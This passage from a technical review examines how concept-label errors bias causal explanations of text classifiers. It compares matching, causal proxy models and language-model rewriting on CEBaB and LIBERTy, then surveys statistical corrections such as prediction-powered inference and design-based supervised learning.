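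The best method compared embeddings instead of using predicted concept labels at test time. The embeddings came from an encoder fine-tuned to predict the same outcome as the explained models. The method beat Approx by 0.22 when explaining DeBERTa, which was also fine-tuned for this task, but by only 0.05 when explaining GPT-4o. Part of its success may therefore depend on how closely the encoder resembles the explained model.

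This advantage may well not be general. When Gat and colleagues tried the same idea on CEBaB, with an encoder fine-tuned to predict star ratings, the error was 0.66, the same as for random matches. Such an encoder will tend to choose a match whose rating is similar to the original review's. If better food should raise the rating by two stars, a match with an unchanged rating hides most of the effect. This problem may be less serious in LIBERTy, where each outcome depends on more concepts and changing one of them often makes less difference.

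### What deliberate label errors would show

An experimenter who has the true values can also corrupt them at a chosen rate and measure how fast an explanation method gets worse. The earlier logistic example, where improving the food raises the probability by 0.55 if the service is good and by 0.61 if it is bad, shows what to expect. Suppose half the reviews describe good service. The table gives the mean absolute error when a fixed share of the service labels for new reviews is wrong and everything else is correct.

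| Service labels flipped | S-Learner | Approx |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| 20% | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| 50% | 0.033 | 0.097 |

At a 50% label error rate, the labels are no better than chance, so Approx's error of 0.097 is what it would be if the method ignored service altogether. At a 10% label error rate, Approx's error is a fifth of that, so the predicted labels keep four fifths of the benefit of matching on service. The proportional estimate for CEBaB above uses the same reasoning.

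The error averages 0.019 because nine out of ten explanations are exactly right and the tenth is wrong by 0.19, about a third of the effect. A researcher comparing methods over thousands of edit pairs would hardly notice this. But someone who wants to know why a classifier rejected a particular application can't tell whether the explanation they received is one of the wrong ones.

Noise from other sources also makes label errors harder to see in a benchmark. Suppose differences in wording already give Approx's estimates a root-mean-square error of 0.20. Adding an unrelated label error of 0.19 raises this to 0.28, an increase of 0.08 instead of 0.19. As matching methods improve in other respects, the same wrong labels will account for a larger share of the remaining error.

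Corrupting *training* labels is a different test, and a natural one for concept bottleneck models, which Toker and colleagues list among the main approaches to concept-based explanation. These models first predict concept values from the input, then calculate an answer from those values alone. A model trained on flipped labels may learn the concepts badly and give worse answers. The damage is usually measured by how often the answers are right, but an explanation method has to describe a classifier's behaviour accurately even when the classifier is wrong.

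The effects of noise in training labels are therefore only indirect evidence about the effects of noise at test time. A model that learns from thousands of texts can average out many random mistakes, as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones. A new review has only one label for each concept, so there are no others to correct a mistake. But training noise can also do more harm than test-time noise, as with the biased regression coefficients described earlier.

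Random flips may also imitate a concept classifier poorly, because the classifier's mistakes may be differential. An experiment that flips labels at random could underestimate the damage to average effects, even at the right error rate. Running the methods once with a real classifier's predictions and once with the true values would include any differential error.

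## Can a method do without test-time labels?

A wrong concept label for a new review cannot affect an explanation method that doesn't use such labels. TCAV, INLP and CausaLM don't need them, but as tested on CEBaB they cannot properly estimate the effect of replacing a complaint with praise. Causal proxy models and language models that rewrite the review can estimate this effect. Both use only the text and the intervened value, and both had much lower errors on CEBaB than Approx and the S-Learner. They still depend on information about the control concepts, but they get it from the text instead of from labels.

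### Training a proxy to predict the changed output

A *causal proxy model* starts as a copy of the explained model. Wu and colleagues train the copy to predict what the explained model would output if one concept in the input changed. The simpler version has an input token for each value a concept can change to. CEBaB has four concepts with three values each, so the proxy needs twelve tokens, one of which means "service becomes positive". To predict the explained model's output if the service in the lobster review were good, we append this token to the unedited review, and the proxy outputs a probability for each star rating.

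The training data are pairs of texts, x and x′, that differ in one concept. Write f for the explained model, g for the proxy and t for the token that names the change. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

imitation loss = CE( f(x), g(x) )

counterfactual loss = CE( f(x′), g(x, t) )

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the proxy's probabilities equal the explained model's. The imitation loss keeps the proxy's ordinary predictions close to the explained model's. In the counterfactual loss, the explained model processes the changed text, but the proxy gets only the original text and the token, so it has to learn how the change would affect the explained model's output. The counterfactual loss has three times the weight of the imitation loss. At test time, the estimated effect is g(x, t) − f(x).

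The token specifies c′ but not c, so nobody has to label the factual value. If the review already praises the service, the correct effect is zero. Wu and colleagues teach the proxy this by including pairs of identical texts in one of their two kinds of training data.

The hidden-state version has no special tokens. It reserves a slice of the proxy's internal representation for each concept, which for BERT is 192 of the 768 numbers in one vector. To change the service to positive, one runs the proxy on a *source text* that praises the service, copies the service slice from that run, and inserts it while the proxy processes the lobster review. The loss is

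hidden-state loss = CE( f(x′), g(x with the slice from s) )

where s is the source text. The inserted slice is the proxy's only information about the change, so training pushes everything relevant about service into that slice. A further loss trains a small classifier to predict each concept's label from its slice. For BERT, removing this classifier raised the L2 error only from 0.45 to 0.47, but removing the hidden-state loss raised it to 0.79.

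This version needs a test-time label for the source text, but not for the review being explained. The source text must have the value c′, and Wu and colleagues choose it from the labelled training set. They also tried using the small classifier's predicted labels for this step. For RoBERTa, the L2 error was 0.47 with human labels, 0.44 with predicted labels and 0.72 with a source text chosen at random. Results for the other three explained models were similar, with human and predicted labels within 0.02 of each other.

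Predicted labels may do so well here because the classifier's input is the same slice that the method copies. If the classifier labels the slice positive, the slice probably has the intended effect, even if a human would label the text differently. A user could also avoid the problem by choosing twelve clear source texts by hand, one for each value of each concept.

### How well the proxies work, and what they need in training

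Wu and colleagues got their training pairs from two sources. The inclusive training set, which contains human edits, gave 19,684 pairs. The second source was the 1,755 training texts that they list as observational data, without the edits. From these, they paired texts whose labels differ in exactly one concept, which gave 74,574 pairs. The table shows the errors for BERT as a five-star classifier.

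| Method | Training pairs | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | None | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| S-Learner | Sampled | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| S-Learner | Human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Proxy, input token | Sampled | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, input token | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy, hidden state | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the proxies' advantage to the counterfactual loss. Having more data does not explain it, because adding the same texts to the S-Learner's training data hardly helped. The S-Learner also reduces each review to four labels, so it cannot distinguish a mild complaint about the food from a strong one.

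Approx uses the same kind of match as a sampled pair, yet its L2 error for BERT was 0.81. The difference is probably due to averaging. Approx compares the review with one other diner's review, whose wording may be unusually warm or cold. The proxy is trained on many matches for similar reviews, and the cross-entropy is lowest when it predicts roughly their average output. Human edits work better still because they keep most of the original wording, so the proxy can learn how the effect depends on that wording.

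In an appendix, Wu and colleagues rerun Approx and describe its matches as having the concept labels of the true counterfactual. This suggests that the rerun matched on human labels, whereas the original CEBaB experiment used predicted ones. All twelve scores, across four explained models and three distance measures, are within 0.01 of the original scores. If the rerun did use human labels, they gave Approx almost no benefit on this benchmark. The evidence is only suggestive, because the rerun may have used the original code, which predicts the labels with a concept classifier.

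Sampling pairs requires labels for all the concepts of every training review, so the method needs labels during training instead of at test time. People can supply these labels once. If a classifier supplies them instead, its errors bias the proxy. In the earlier example where food and service each add 0.3 to the output, random errors in 10% of the service labels raised Approx's average estimate for food from 0.300 to 0.384. A proxy that learned the average output of those mismatched pairs would have the same bias, even though it uses no labels at test time.

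Human edits avoid this problem, but they are expensive. They also make the test easier, because the reference effects come from edits collected in the same way. When crowdworkers edit a review to describe better service, they may also make the rest of it sound happier. A proxy trained on their edits will learn to predict this side effect, and the prediction will count as correct on CEBaB.

A proxy can also be wrong about the control concepts, and its mistakes are hard to find because it outputs only probabilities. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used the hidden-state version to set food to "unknown" in the test reviews. This weakened the correlation between the food label and the predicted rating by 57.5%, as intended, but it also affected the correlations for other concepts. Some of that is expected because diners who like the food tend to like the service too. The rest may occur because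 the food slice contains information about other concepts, but the correlations alone can't separate the two causes.

### Asking a language model to rewrite the review

The other approach is to create the missing text. Gat and colleagues have a language model rewrite the review with one concept changed, then run the model being explained on both versions and take the difference between its outputs. This method doesn't require training a proxy, and it works even if the model being explained can only be queried.

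The prompt gives the concept's current value and its new one, and asks the language model to keep the confounders fixed. Whether mediators should also stay fixed depends on which effect is being estimated. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes to a doctor about a cough and a sore throat, where the cough may have caused the sore throat. If the goal is to estimate the cough's direct effect on a diagnosis model, the rewrite should remove the cough and leave the sore throat. For the total effect, the sore throat may change too.

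They tested ChatGPT with no examples and with three examples of human edits. They also tested T5, a much smaller model, after fine-tuning it on the human edits in CEBaB's inclusive training set. The errors below are averaged over the same five explained models, 24 concept changes and three distance measures as their matching experiments. The times are for a single rewrite in 2023.

| Rewriter | Error, one rewrite | Error, ten rewrites | Seconds per review |
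|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.52 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 | 2.45 |

The largest of these errors is still far below those of learned matching (0.52) and Approx (0.58). A rewrite keeps the diner's wording, so the explained model's response to that wording mostly cancels in the subtraction. For BERT, the fine-tuned T5 had an L2 error of 0.42, close to the 0.45 of the proxies trained on human edits, but the two experiments used different copies of BERT and averaged the scores differently.

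Averaging over ten rewrites reduced the error by only 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.09 for Approx. Most of the remaining error therefore does not come from random variation between rewrites. Some of it comes from the reference, which is a single human edit, and some may come from mistakes the language model makes every time.

Rewriting can also involve concept labels in the choice of prompt examples. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite reviews, their instruction named only the concept and its new value. But the prompt also included six example edits, chosen from reviews with the same factual value and the same overall sentiment as the review to be explained. Without human labels for the new review, someone would have to predict both. Gat and colleagues didn't need to select examples this way with ChatGPT, and they required only twelve human edits in total, three for each concept.

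### How a rewriter can get the control concepts wrong

To change only what a review says about the service, a rewriter must know which words are about the service. This is easy in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", where the rewriter can copy "Excellent lobster and decor" without judging whether it is favourable. Copying avoids some mistakes that a concept classifier would make. A classifier may misread a sarcastic comment about a "lovely cold steak", but a rewriter that copies the comment preserves its meaning.

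Copying the original wording isn't enough when one phrase covers several concepts. Suppose a diner writes "We hated everything about this place except the music". Rewriting the review to make only the service positive requires deciding what "everything" includes and stating separately that the food and decor were bad. A rewriter that just changes "hated" to "loved" also alters the food and ambiance.

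Such a mistake has the same effect as a wrong control label in Approx. In the earlier logistic example, a rewriter that improves the description of the food but turns the praise for the service into a complaint gives an estimate of 0.35 instead of 0.55. If it fails to change the description of the food, the estimate is zero, as when the S-Learner has the wrong factual value. With rewriting, however, a user can read the result and notice the mistake.

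Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals rank average effects correctly, but their definition of an approximate counterfactual assumes that its errors average to zero. Side effects may violate this assumption. If a language model tends to make the service sound better whenever it improves the food, the errors don't cancel out, and the estimated effect of food is too large.

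They did guard against side effects when using rewrites to train their matching method. They ran concept classifiers on ChatGPT's rewrites and removed a rewrite from the good matches if the predictions showed that a control concept had changed. Without this filter, the error in the test with misleading candidates rose from 0.58 to 0.64. The filter made no difference on the original candidates.

They did not filter the rewrites used directly as explanations, but a program could do so by comparing the predicted concept values before and after each rewrite and requesting a new version if any control concept had changed. This would use predicted labels again, but errors in them would matter less. If the classifier mislabels a sentence about the service that appears unchanged in both texts, it will probably mislabel it both times, and the comparison will still correctly show no change.

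### Evidence on side effects

Several later papers treat side effects as a practical problem. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a finding that counterfactual edits can unintentionally change other attributes of the people in a text, most notably their professions, because of biases in the language model and its training data. This would be a serious error when studying a model that screens job applications, since a change of profession could easily affect the output more than a change in the attribute under study.

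One response is a stricter prompt. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which measures whether language models explain their answers faithfully, the prompt lists all the concepts in a question and marks each one to keep or to change. The language model making the edit must also comment on whether the edit created any contradictions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) adds more detailed rules. The language model must edit only the clauses that state the concept and add no new facts. For the phrase "a gay man", for example, a change of gender should give "a gay woman" and a change of sexual orientation "a straight man". Such rules make edits easier to check, but they suit texts that give each attribute its own clause better than ordinary reviews.

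*RATE* (2024) corrects for side effects by rewriting twice. It estimates how attributes such as length and sentiment affect reward models, which score the answers of language models. A language model rewrites a text to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The estimate compares these two rewrites instead of one rewrite and the original. Suppose the true effect is 0.55, and every rewrite also tidies the prose, which adds 0.05 to the score. Comparing one rewrite with the original would give 0.60, but comparing the two rewrites gives 0.55 because both have the tidier prose.

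*RATE* found significantly different estimates with single and double rewrites, so rewriting itself evidently affected the scores. But the second rewrite cancels only the side effects that both versions share. If the language model makes the service better or worse along with the food, the error remains.

### Why rewriting did worse on LIBERTy

The results were reversed on LIBERTy. When Toker and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the texts, the mean error was 0.55, compared with 0.45 for Approx and 0.34 for the best matching method. Order-faithfulness was 0.49, so the rewrites ranked pairs of changes about as well as chance.

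Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to LIBERTy's reference texts, which are derived from equations instead of edited by humans. Under those equations, changing a nurse's gender may also change her licence and department, and a rewriter has no way of knowing which other details to alter.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Approx also tries to hold every other concept fixed and still had a lower error than rewriting on all three datasets. Toker and colleagues mention that Approx has another advantage, because its matches come from the same process as the texts to be explained. GPT-4o wrote both, while Gemini wrote the edits. The three fine-tuned models had learned from GPT-4o's texts, so they may have responded to Gemini's style as well as to the changed concept.

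Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the job applications with the three fine-tuned models. The results suggest that unintended changes also played a part.

| What the prompt says about other concepts | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Keep all of them fixed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Keep the confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Keep the confounders fixed, and mention the mediators | 0.57 | 0.54 |

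The best scores came from keeping everything fixed, even though the reference effects let mediators change. Gemini's wrong changes to concepts apparently did more harm than leaving mediators unchanged. However, the paper's text names the last prompt as the best, and the main results use it, so those results may slightly understate what rewriting can do.

A rewriter also can't preserve a concept that the text doesn't clearly express. Thirteen annotators who checked samples of LIBERTy's texts could find or infer 94% of the concept values GPT-4o was supposed to include, but only 85% in the job applications. A concept classifier would have the same difficulty.

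### Cost and speed

Rewriting is much slower than matching. Gat and colleagues needed about four minutes to explain 100 reviews with ChatGPT and 84 seconds with T5, but only 0.27 seconds with learned matching. Rewriting was cheap even in 2022, when Wu and colleagues paid OpenAI about $50 for roughly 4,000 rewrites, or just over a cent each. Privacy can be a bigger obstacle, because some organisations are not allowed to send medical records or job applications to an outside company.

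A proxy is fast at test time because it takes only one run of a model the size of the explained one. The main drawback is training. Gat and colleagues see the need for a separate proxy for each explained model as a major disadvantage, and any update to the explained model means training its proxy again. Rewrites don't depend on the explained model, so the same set can be used to compare several classifiers or test a later version. Wu and colleagues start each proxy from the explained model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a model like GPT-4o. The losses require only the explained model's outputs, so one could start from a different model, but Wu and colleagues don't test this.

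One way to avoid the extra model is to deploy the proxy itself. For BERT, the input-token proxy trained on sampled pairs predicted star ratings as well as the original classifier, with a macro-F1 of 0.70 for both. Proxies also explain their own predictions better than the original's. With human edits, the hidden-state proxy had an L2 error of 0.38 when explaining its own predictions, compared with 0.45 for the original's. A company that controls its classifier can deploy a proxy instead, but an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use cannot.

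Wu and colleagues also suggest using language models to generate more counterfactual training data. A proxy could then learn from rewrites that people or concept classifiers had already checked, and explain new reviews without waiting for each one to be rewritten. It would still learn any side effects that the checks missed.

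## Can the bias be corrected statistically?

Label errors bias an average effect, but researchers can often estimate this bias and subtract it. The most dependable corrections need human labels for a random sample of texts, usually a few hundred. Social scientists and statisticians developed these corrections for regressions on machine-labelled data. No published paper seems to apply them to concept-based explanation, so their value there is inferred from statistical reasoning.

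The closest work in concept-based explanation solves different problems. *MCCE* (2024) adjusts for concepts that nobody has labelled. Bahadori and Heckerman clean noisy concept labels by predicting each concept from the class label, such as the bird's species, and training on these predictions. This removes distortions caused by a photograph's context if the context is unrelated to the species. With restaurant reviews, it would mean predicting the food label from the star rating, so all four-star reviews would get the same value for food.

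### Inverting the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix M records how often a classifier gives each label to texts with each true value. If it is known from human-labelled data, one can work back from the labelled groups to the true ones. For each label, count the reviews and add up the explained model's outputs. If the errors are non-differential, then on average

labelled counts = M × true counts

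labelled sums = M × true sums

Multiplying both by the inverse of M recovers the true counts and sums, and dividing the sums by the counts gives the mean outputs.

In the earlier example, food and service each added 0.3 to the output, and errors in 10% of the service labels raised the estimated effect of food from 0.300 to 0.384. Suppose the output is 0.2 when both are bad. Of the 500 reviews with good food, the classifier labels the service good in 370, whose outputs add up to 293, and bad in 130, whose outputs add up to 77. For the reviews with good food and good service, the inverse gives

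true count = (0.9 × 370 − 0.1 × 130) / 0.8 = 400

true sum = (0.9 × 293 − 0.1 × 77) / 0.8 = 320

The corrected mean is 320/400 = 0.80, up from 0.79. For bad food and good service, the same calculation changes the mean from 0.41 to 0.50. The effect of food is then 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so the residual confounding is gone.

With CEBaB's four concepts, M is an 81 × 81 matrix, which has far too many entries to estimate from a few hundred reviews. If errors in different concepts are independent, one can build M from four 3 × 3 matrices.

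Dividing by 0.8 also magnifies random noise, and the effect grows as the classifier gets less accurate. The table shows this for a two-valued concept without controls, where half the reviews have each value and the classifier is equally accurate on both.

| Classifier accuracy | Divisor | Standard error multiplied by | Reviews needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 times as many |
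| 90% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 times as many |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 times as many |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 times as many |
| 60% | 0.2 | 5.0 | 25 times as many |

These figures are for error rates that are known exactly. Estimating them from 200 human-checked reviews, 100 with each label, adds a standard error of about 5% of the effect at 90% accuracy and about 35% at 60%.

The correction can make the estimate worse when label errors are differential. In the earlier example with warm and cool wording, food had no effect on the explained model, but the label errors produced an estimate of 0.08. PPV and NPV were both 0.9, so the correction divides 0.08 by 0.8 and gives 0.10, which is further from the true value of zero.

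Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found the same problem in real data. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, and a regression compared the salaries of remote and other jobs. The model tended to miss remote jobs when a long advertisement mentioned remote work only once, and these jobs paid more than the remote jobs it found. In the tenth of the advertisements where remote work was rarest, remote jobs paid 0.42 log points (about 52%) more than other jobs according to the employers' own records, but only 0.14 more according to the predicted labels. Dividing 0.14 by the usual correction factor, here 0.60, raises the estimate only to 0.23.

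### Comparing both kinds of label on a random sample

Error rates alone don't show what the explained model outputs for the mislabelled texts. For concept explanations, this is easy to find out, because anyone with human labels for some reviews can run the explained model on those reviews and measure the bias directly.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general idea. A machine-learning system predicts a quantity for a large number N of cases, and people measure it for a smaller random sample of n. To estimate its mean, take the mean prediction over the large collection and subtract the average error in the sample:

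corrected mean = mean(ŷ) over N cases − mean(ŷ − y) over n cases

Suppose a classifier labels 46% of 10,000 reviews as praising the food. In a random sample of 400 other reviews, it finds praise in 47% and human annotators find it in 41%. The classifier overstates the share by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 40%. The 95% confidence interval is

corrected mean ± 1.96 × √( Var(ŷ − y)/n + Var(ŷ)/N )

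When N is large, the first term dominates. This term depends on how much the classifier's errors vary, so a more accurate classifier gives a narrower interval, but the interval is valid for any classifier.

A concept effect takes one more step, because the predicted label is an input to the analysis and the outcome, f(x), is exact. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case with an estimator known as predict-then-debias. One runs the same analysis three times and combines the results:

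corrected effect = effect(large collection, predicted labels) + [ effect(sample, human labels) − effect(sample, predicted labels) ]

Here is the calculation for the example with warm and cool wording, where the true effect of food is zero. The 400 reviews are an invented random sample.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of food | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 reviews, predicted labels | 0.080 | 0.076 to 0.084 |
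| 400 other reviews, human labels | 0.010 | −0.029 to 0.049 |
| The same 400 reviews, predicted labels | 0.088 | 0.050 to 0.126 |
| Corrected | 0.002 | −0.022 to 0.026 |

The corrected effect is 0.080 + (0.010 − 0.088) = 0.002. Human labels alone also give a valid interval, but making it as narrow as the corrected one would take about 1,080 labels.

The correction works even though the errors are differential. In a random sample, warmly worded complaints that the classifier mistakes for praise are about as common as in the whole collection, and the explained model's outputs for them are just as high. The difference between the two analyses of the sample therefore includes the bias from these complaints, whatever its cause.

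Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, reach a similar result by correcting the labels before the analysis. In design-based supervised learning, a regression g predicts the human label from the machine label and other information about the text. Every text then gets a pseudo-label:

ỹ = g + (R/π) × (y − g)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of selecting the text for human labelling, which the researcher sets. Suppose 100 reviews all complain about the food, g gives each a 0.7 probability of praise, and π is 0.01. The 99 unlabelled reviews keep 0.7, and the labelled one gets 0.7 + 100 × (0 − 0.7) = −69.3. Each value is wrong, but their average is exactly 0, the correct share of praise. The general proof uses only the known selection probability, so it holds even if g is badly wrong or the errors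 are differential. To avoid overfitting, g must not be trained on the text whose pseudo-label it helps to calculate.

Egami and colleagues designed this for labels used as outcomes. Farahat uses the same kind of correction for a label used as a treatment, which is closer to a concept. For food, one would correct the number of reviews with good food and the sum of their outputs:

corrected sum = Σ f·D̂ + Σ over checked reviews of f·(D − D̂)/π

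D is 1 if the human label is "good" and 0 if it is "bad", and D̂ is the predicted label. Repeating the correction for each combination of control concepts gives an adjusted effect, as long as each combination has enough checked reviews. On the LinkedIn data, the correction raised the estimated pay gap from 0.086 to 0.14 log points.

Tests on labels used as outcomes support the theory. Egami and colleagues used a language model that was right 78% of the time to estimate the share of misinformation in 500 texts. Its estimate was off by 9 percentage points, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in fewer than 1% of trials. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. For toxicity, where the language model was right only 57%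 of the time, the corrected estimate was barely more accurate than human labels alone (a typical error of 4.9 points against 5.0). *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently found that prediction-powered intervals had their nominal coverage, while an older correction that models the relation between predictions and true values did not.

Angelopoulos (2023) points out in *PPI++* that a poor classifier can make the original prediction-powered intervals wider than those from human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. Kluger and colleagues also adapt to prediction quality by multiplying both estimates from predicted labels by a tuning factor. If the predictions are useless, the factor falls to about zero, leaving only the estimate from human labels.

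### How many human labels, and for which texts?

Adding machine-labelled texts does not make up for having too few human labels. Farahat splits the variance of the corrected estimate into a part that shrinks with the size of the whole collection and a part that shrinks only with the number of checked texts. For a simple random sample from a large collection, the second part gives the rule

human labels needed = S² / v

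where v is the variance one is willing to accept and S is the standard deviation of the individual texts' contributions to the correction. In the example with warm and cool wording, S is 0.24. A standard error of 0.01 therefore takes 0.24²/0.01² = 576 human labels, compared with 1,600 without the classifier.

This makes fixed percentages a poor guide to how many expert labels are needed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that labeling 5–10% of a collection is typically enough. For CEBaB, that means 88 to 176 texts in the exclusive training set and 586 to 1,173 in the inclusive one. Yet the same correction needs about the same number of labels in both. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) instead calculates the number from a pilot study that measures how well the language model's scores predict human ones. If the pilot overestimates this,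 the final estimate will be less precise than planned.

In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two main approaches, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, on four text collections with between 200 and 5,000 expert labels. They used at least 200 because the corrections became unstable with fewer. Design-based supervised learning usually had the lower error, but on one collection it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone, and they could not explain why. They tested only labels used as outcomes, so the minimum of 200 may not apply to concepts. With several control concepts, 200 labels would probably be too few, because some combinations of values would rarely occur in the sample.

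The choice of texts to check also matters. A common check is to read a sample of the texts that the classifier flagged and count the mistakes. On the LinkedIn data, this check would have found few mistakes, since about 95% of the flagged advertisements really were remote according to their text. But the language model had missed 55% of the jobs that employers marked as remote, and these misses caused the bias. Farahat therefore samples both flagged and unflagged texts. A random sample of 250 advertisements would have contained only about 18 misses, so Farahat reads more texts where errors matter most. To keep the result unbiased, the analysis weights each text by 1/π, where π is the probability of sampling that text.

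The human labels must also be independent of the explained model's output. Farahat hides the salary from the person who decides whether a job is remote, because someone who sees it may be more inclined to call a well-paid job remote. For concept explanations, annotators should not see the rating that the explained model gave the review. The sample should also exclude reviews that the concept classifier was trained on, since it probably makes fewer mistakes on those. A researcher who has to use the same human labels for training and correction can split them in half or apply *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which uses the data more efficiently.

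These methods require a random sample of labelled texts, and CEBaB's existing labels are not quite that, because labels are missing mainly where annotators disagreed. A correction based on the remaining texts would leave out many of the hardest cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. The comparison used only 20 texts, but it suggests that expert labels are least reliable on the texts where they would be most useful for a correction.

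*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) applies the correction twice. Ordinary annotators label the random sample, and an expert labels a random part of it, chosen so that texts the annotators disagreed on are more likely to be included. The expert's labels correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the classifier's. In simulations, this reduced the error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels. The method still assumes that the expert's labels are right.

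### Using the classifier's probabilities

A classifier's probabilities can also reduce bias, depending on where the calculation uses them. If an explanation method has already learned from correct labels, averaging over the probabilities for the new reviews can remove the remaining error in the average effect. In the earlier Approx example, 20% of the reviews that complained about the food praised the service, but the classifier labelled 26% that way, which raised the average effect from 0.300 to 0.318.

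Suppose the classifier instead reports calibrated probabilities. Of the reviews it labels as praising the service, 69% really do, and of the others, 2.7% do, so it reports 0.69 and 0.027. The average probability is then 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.20, the correct share, and the bias disappears. If the classifier is overconfident and reports 0.99 and 0.01, the average probability is 0.265 and the estimate is 0.319, slightly worse than with hard labels.

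Fitting a model to probabilities is riskier. One approach splits each review between the two groups, so a review with a 0.9 probability of good food counts as nine tenths of a good-food review and one tenth of a bad-food review. Another enters the probability as a number in a linear regression. The table compares the two approaches for a true effect of 1.90 stars. The errors are non-differential, and 10% of the reviews in each labelled group belong in the other.

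| Probability of good food, for reviews labelled good and bad | Reviews split between groups | Probability entered in regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (hard labels) | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 (overconfident) | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 (calibrated) | 1.22 | 1.90 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 (underconfident) | 0.61 | 3.80 |

Splitting makes the attenuation worse even when the probabilities are calibrated, because it puts part of every correctly labelled review in the wrong group. The regression gives the right answer with calibrated probabilities, because the labelled groups differ by 1.52 stars and by 0.8 in the probability of good food, and 1.52/0.8 = 1.90. It corrects almost nothing when the probabilities are overconfident, and doubles the effect when they are underconfident.

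Even good calibration doesn't help with differential errors. In the example with warm and cool wording, 90% of the reviews labelled good have good food, so a probability of 0.9 is calibrated overall. But the share is 83% for warm reviews and 100% for cool ones. The regression therefore gives food an effect of 0.08/0.8 = 0.10 when the true effect is zero. Kluger and colleagues make the same objection to regression calibration, the general name for this kind of correction. An alternative, multiple imputation, fills in the uncertain values several times, using the outcome as well as the other data. It allows for differential errors but relies on a model of how the true values are distributed. Kluger and colleagues cite experiments in which its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

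Probabilities seem more useful when combined with human labels. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three language models label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, and used the labels as outcomes in regressions. Without correction, probabilities gave a lower error than hard labels in only five of nine comparisons. With a human-labelled sample, the error was lower in all nine, by 3–21% with a prediction-powered correction and by 1–4% with design-based supervised learning. The human labels remove the bias in either case, and the extra detail in the probabilities reduces the noise.

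### Bounds when there are no human labels

Without human labels, one can still calculate how far a given amount of label error could move the estimate. Suppose half the reviews are labelled good, and a share e of each labelled group is wrong. Then

true difference = estimated difference + 2e × (w_bad − w_good)

where w_bad is the explained model's mean output for reviews wrongly labelled bad, and w_good is its mean output for those wrongly labelled good. This holds for differential errors too. Nobody knows the two means, but if the output is a probability, they can differ by at most 1. The true difference therefore lies within 2e of the estimate.

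With e at 10%, an estimate of 0.55 means that the true difference is between 0.35 and 0.75. Its sign is certain unless more than 27.5% of the labels are wrong. An estimate of 0.08 means that the true difference is between −0.12 and 0.28, so even its sign is uncertain. The explained model's actual outputs can narrow these bounds. In the example with warm and cool wording, the outputs are always 0.4 or 0.8, so w_bad and w_good can differ by at most 0.4. This narrows the bounds for the estimate of 0.08 to 0 and 0.16, and the true value, zero, is the lower bound.

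A sensitivity analysis instead calculates what would have to be true for the result to be wrong. For label error at e = 10% to account for the entire estimate of 0.08, the outputs for reviews wrongly labelled good would have to average 0.4 higher than for those wrongly labelled bad. A researcher can then judge whether that difference is plausible. The error rate is also a guess, perhaps taken from a benchmark such as CEBaB, so it is sensible to try several values.

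These bounds apply to a difference between two groups, so they don't remove confounding. One could calculate them separately for each combination of control concepts, but this works only if the control labels are correct. Farahat cites work by the economists Erich Battistin and Barbara Sianesi that bounds the effect of a misclassified treatment while adjusting for other observed variables.

Even a careful reader can't determine the true value from some texts. The language model missed some LinkedIn jobs that employers had recorded as remote, and about half of those jobs' advertisements didn't mention the work arrangement. Farahat reports the result both with the employer's record for such cases and with all of them treated as not remote. When annotators disagree about a concept label, one could similarly calculate the effect under each value they proposed.

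### Why an individual explanation can still be wrong

None of these corrections identifies which unchecked reviews have the wrong label. A pseudo-label of −69.3 is useful in an average but meaningless as a description of one review, and the 99 unchecked complaints all keep their wrong value of 0.7. Egami and colleagues state that their method does not cover tasks that require classifying each document.

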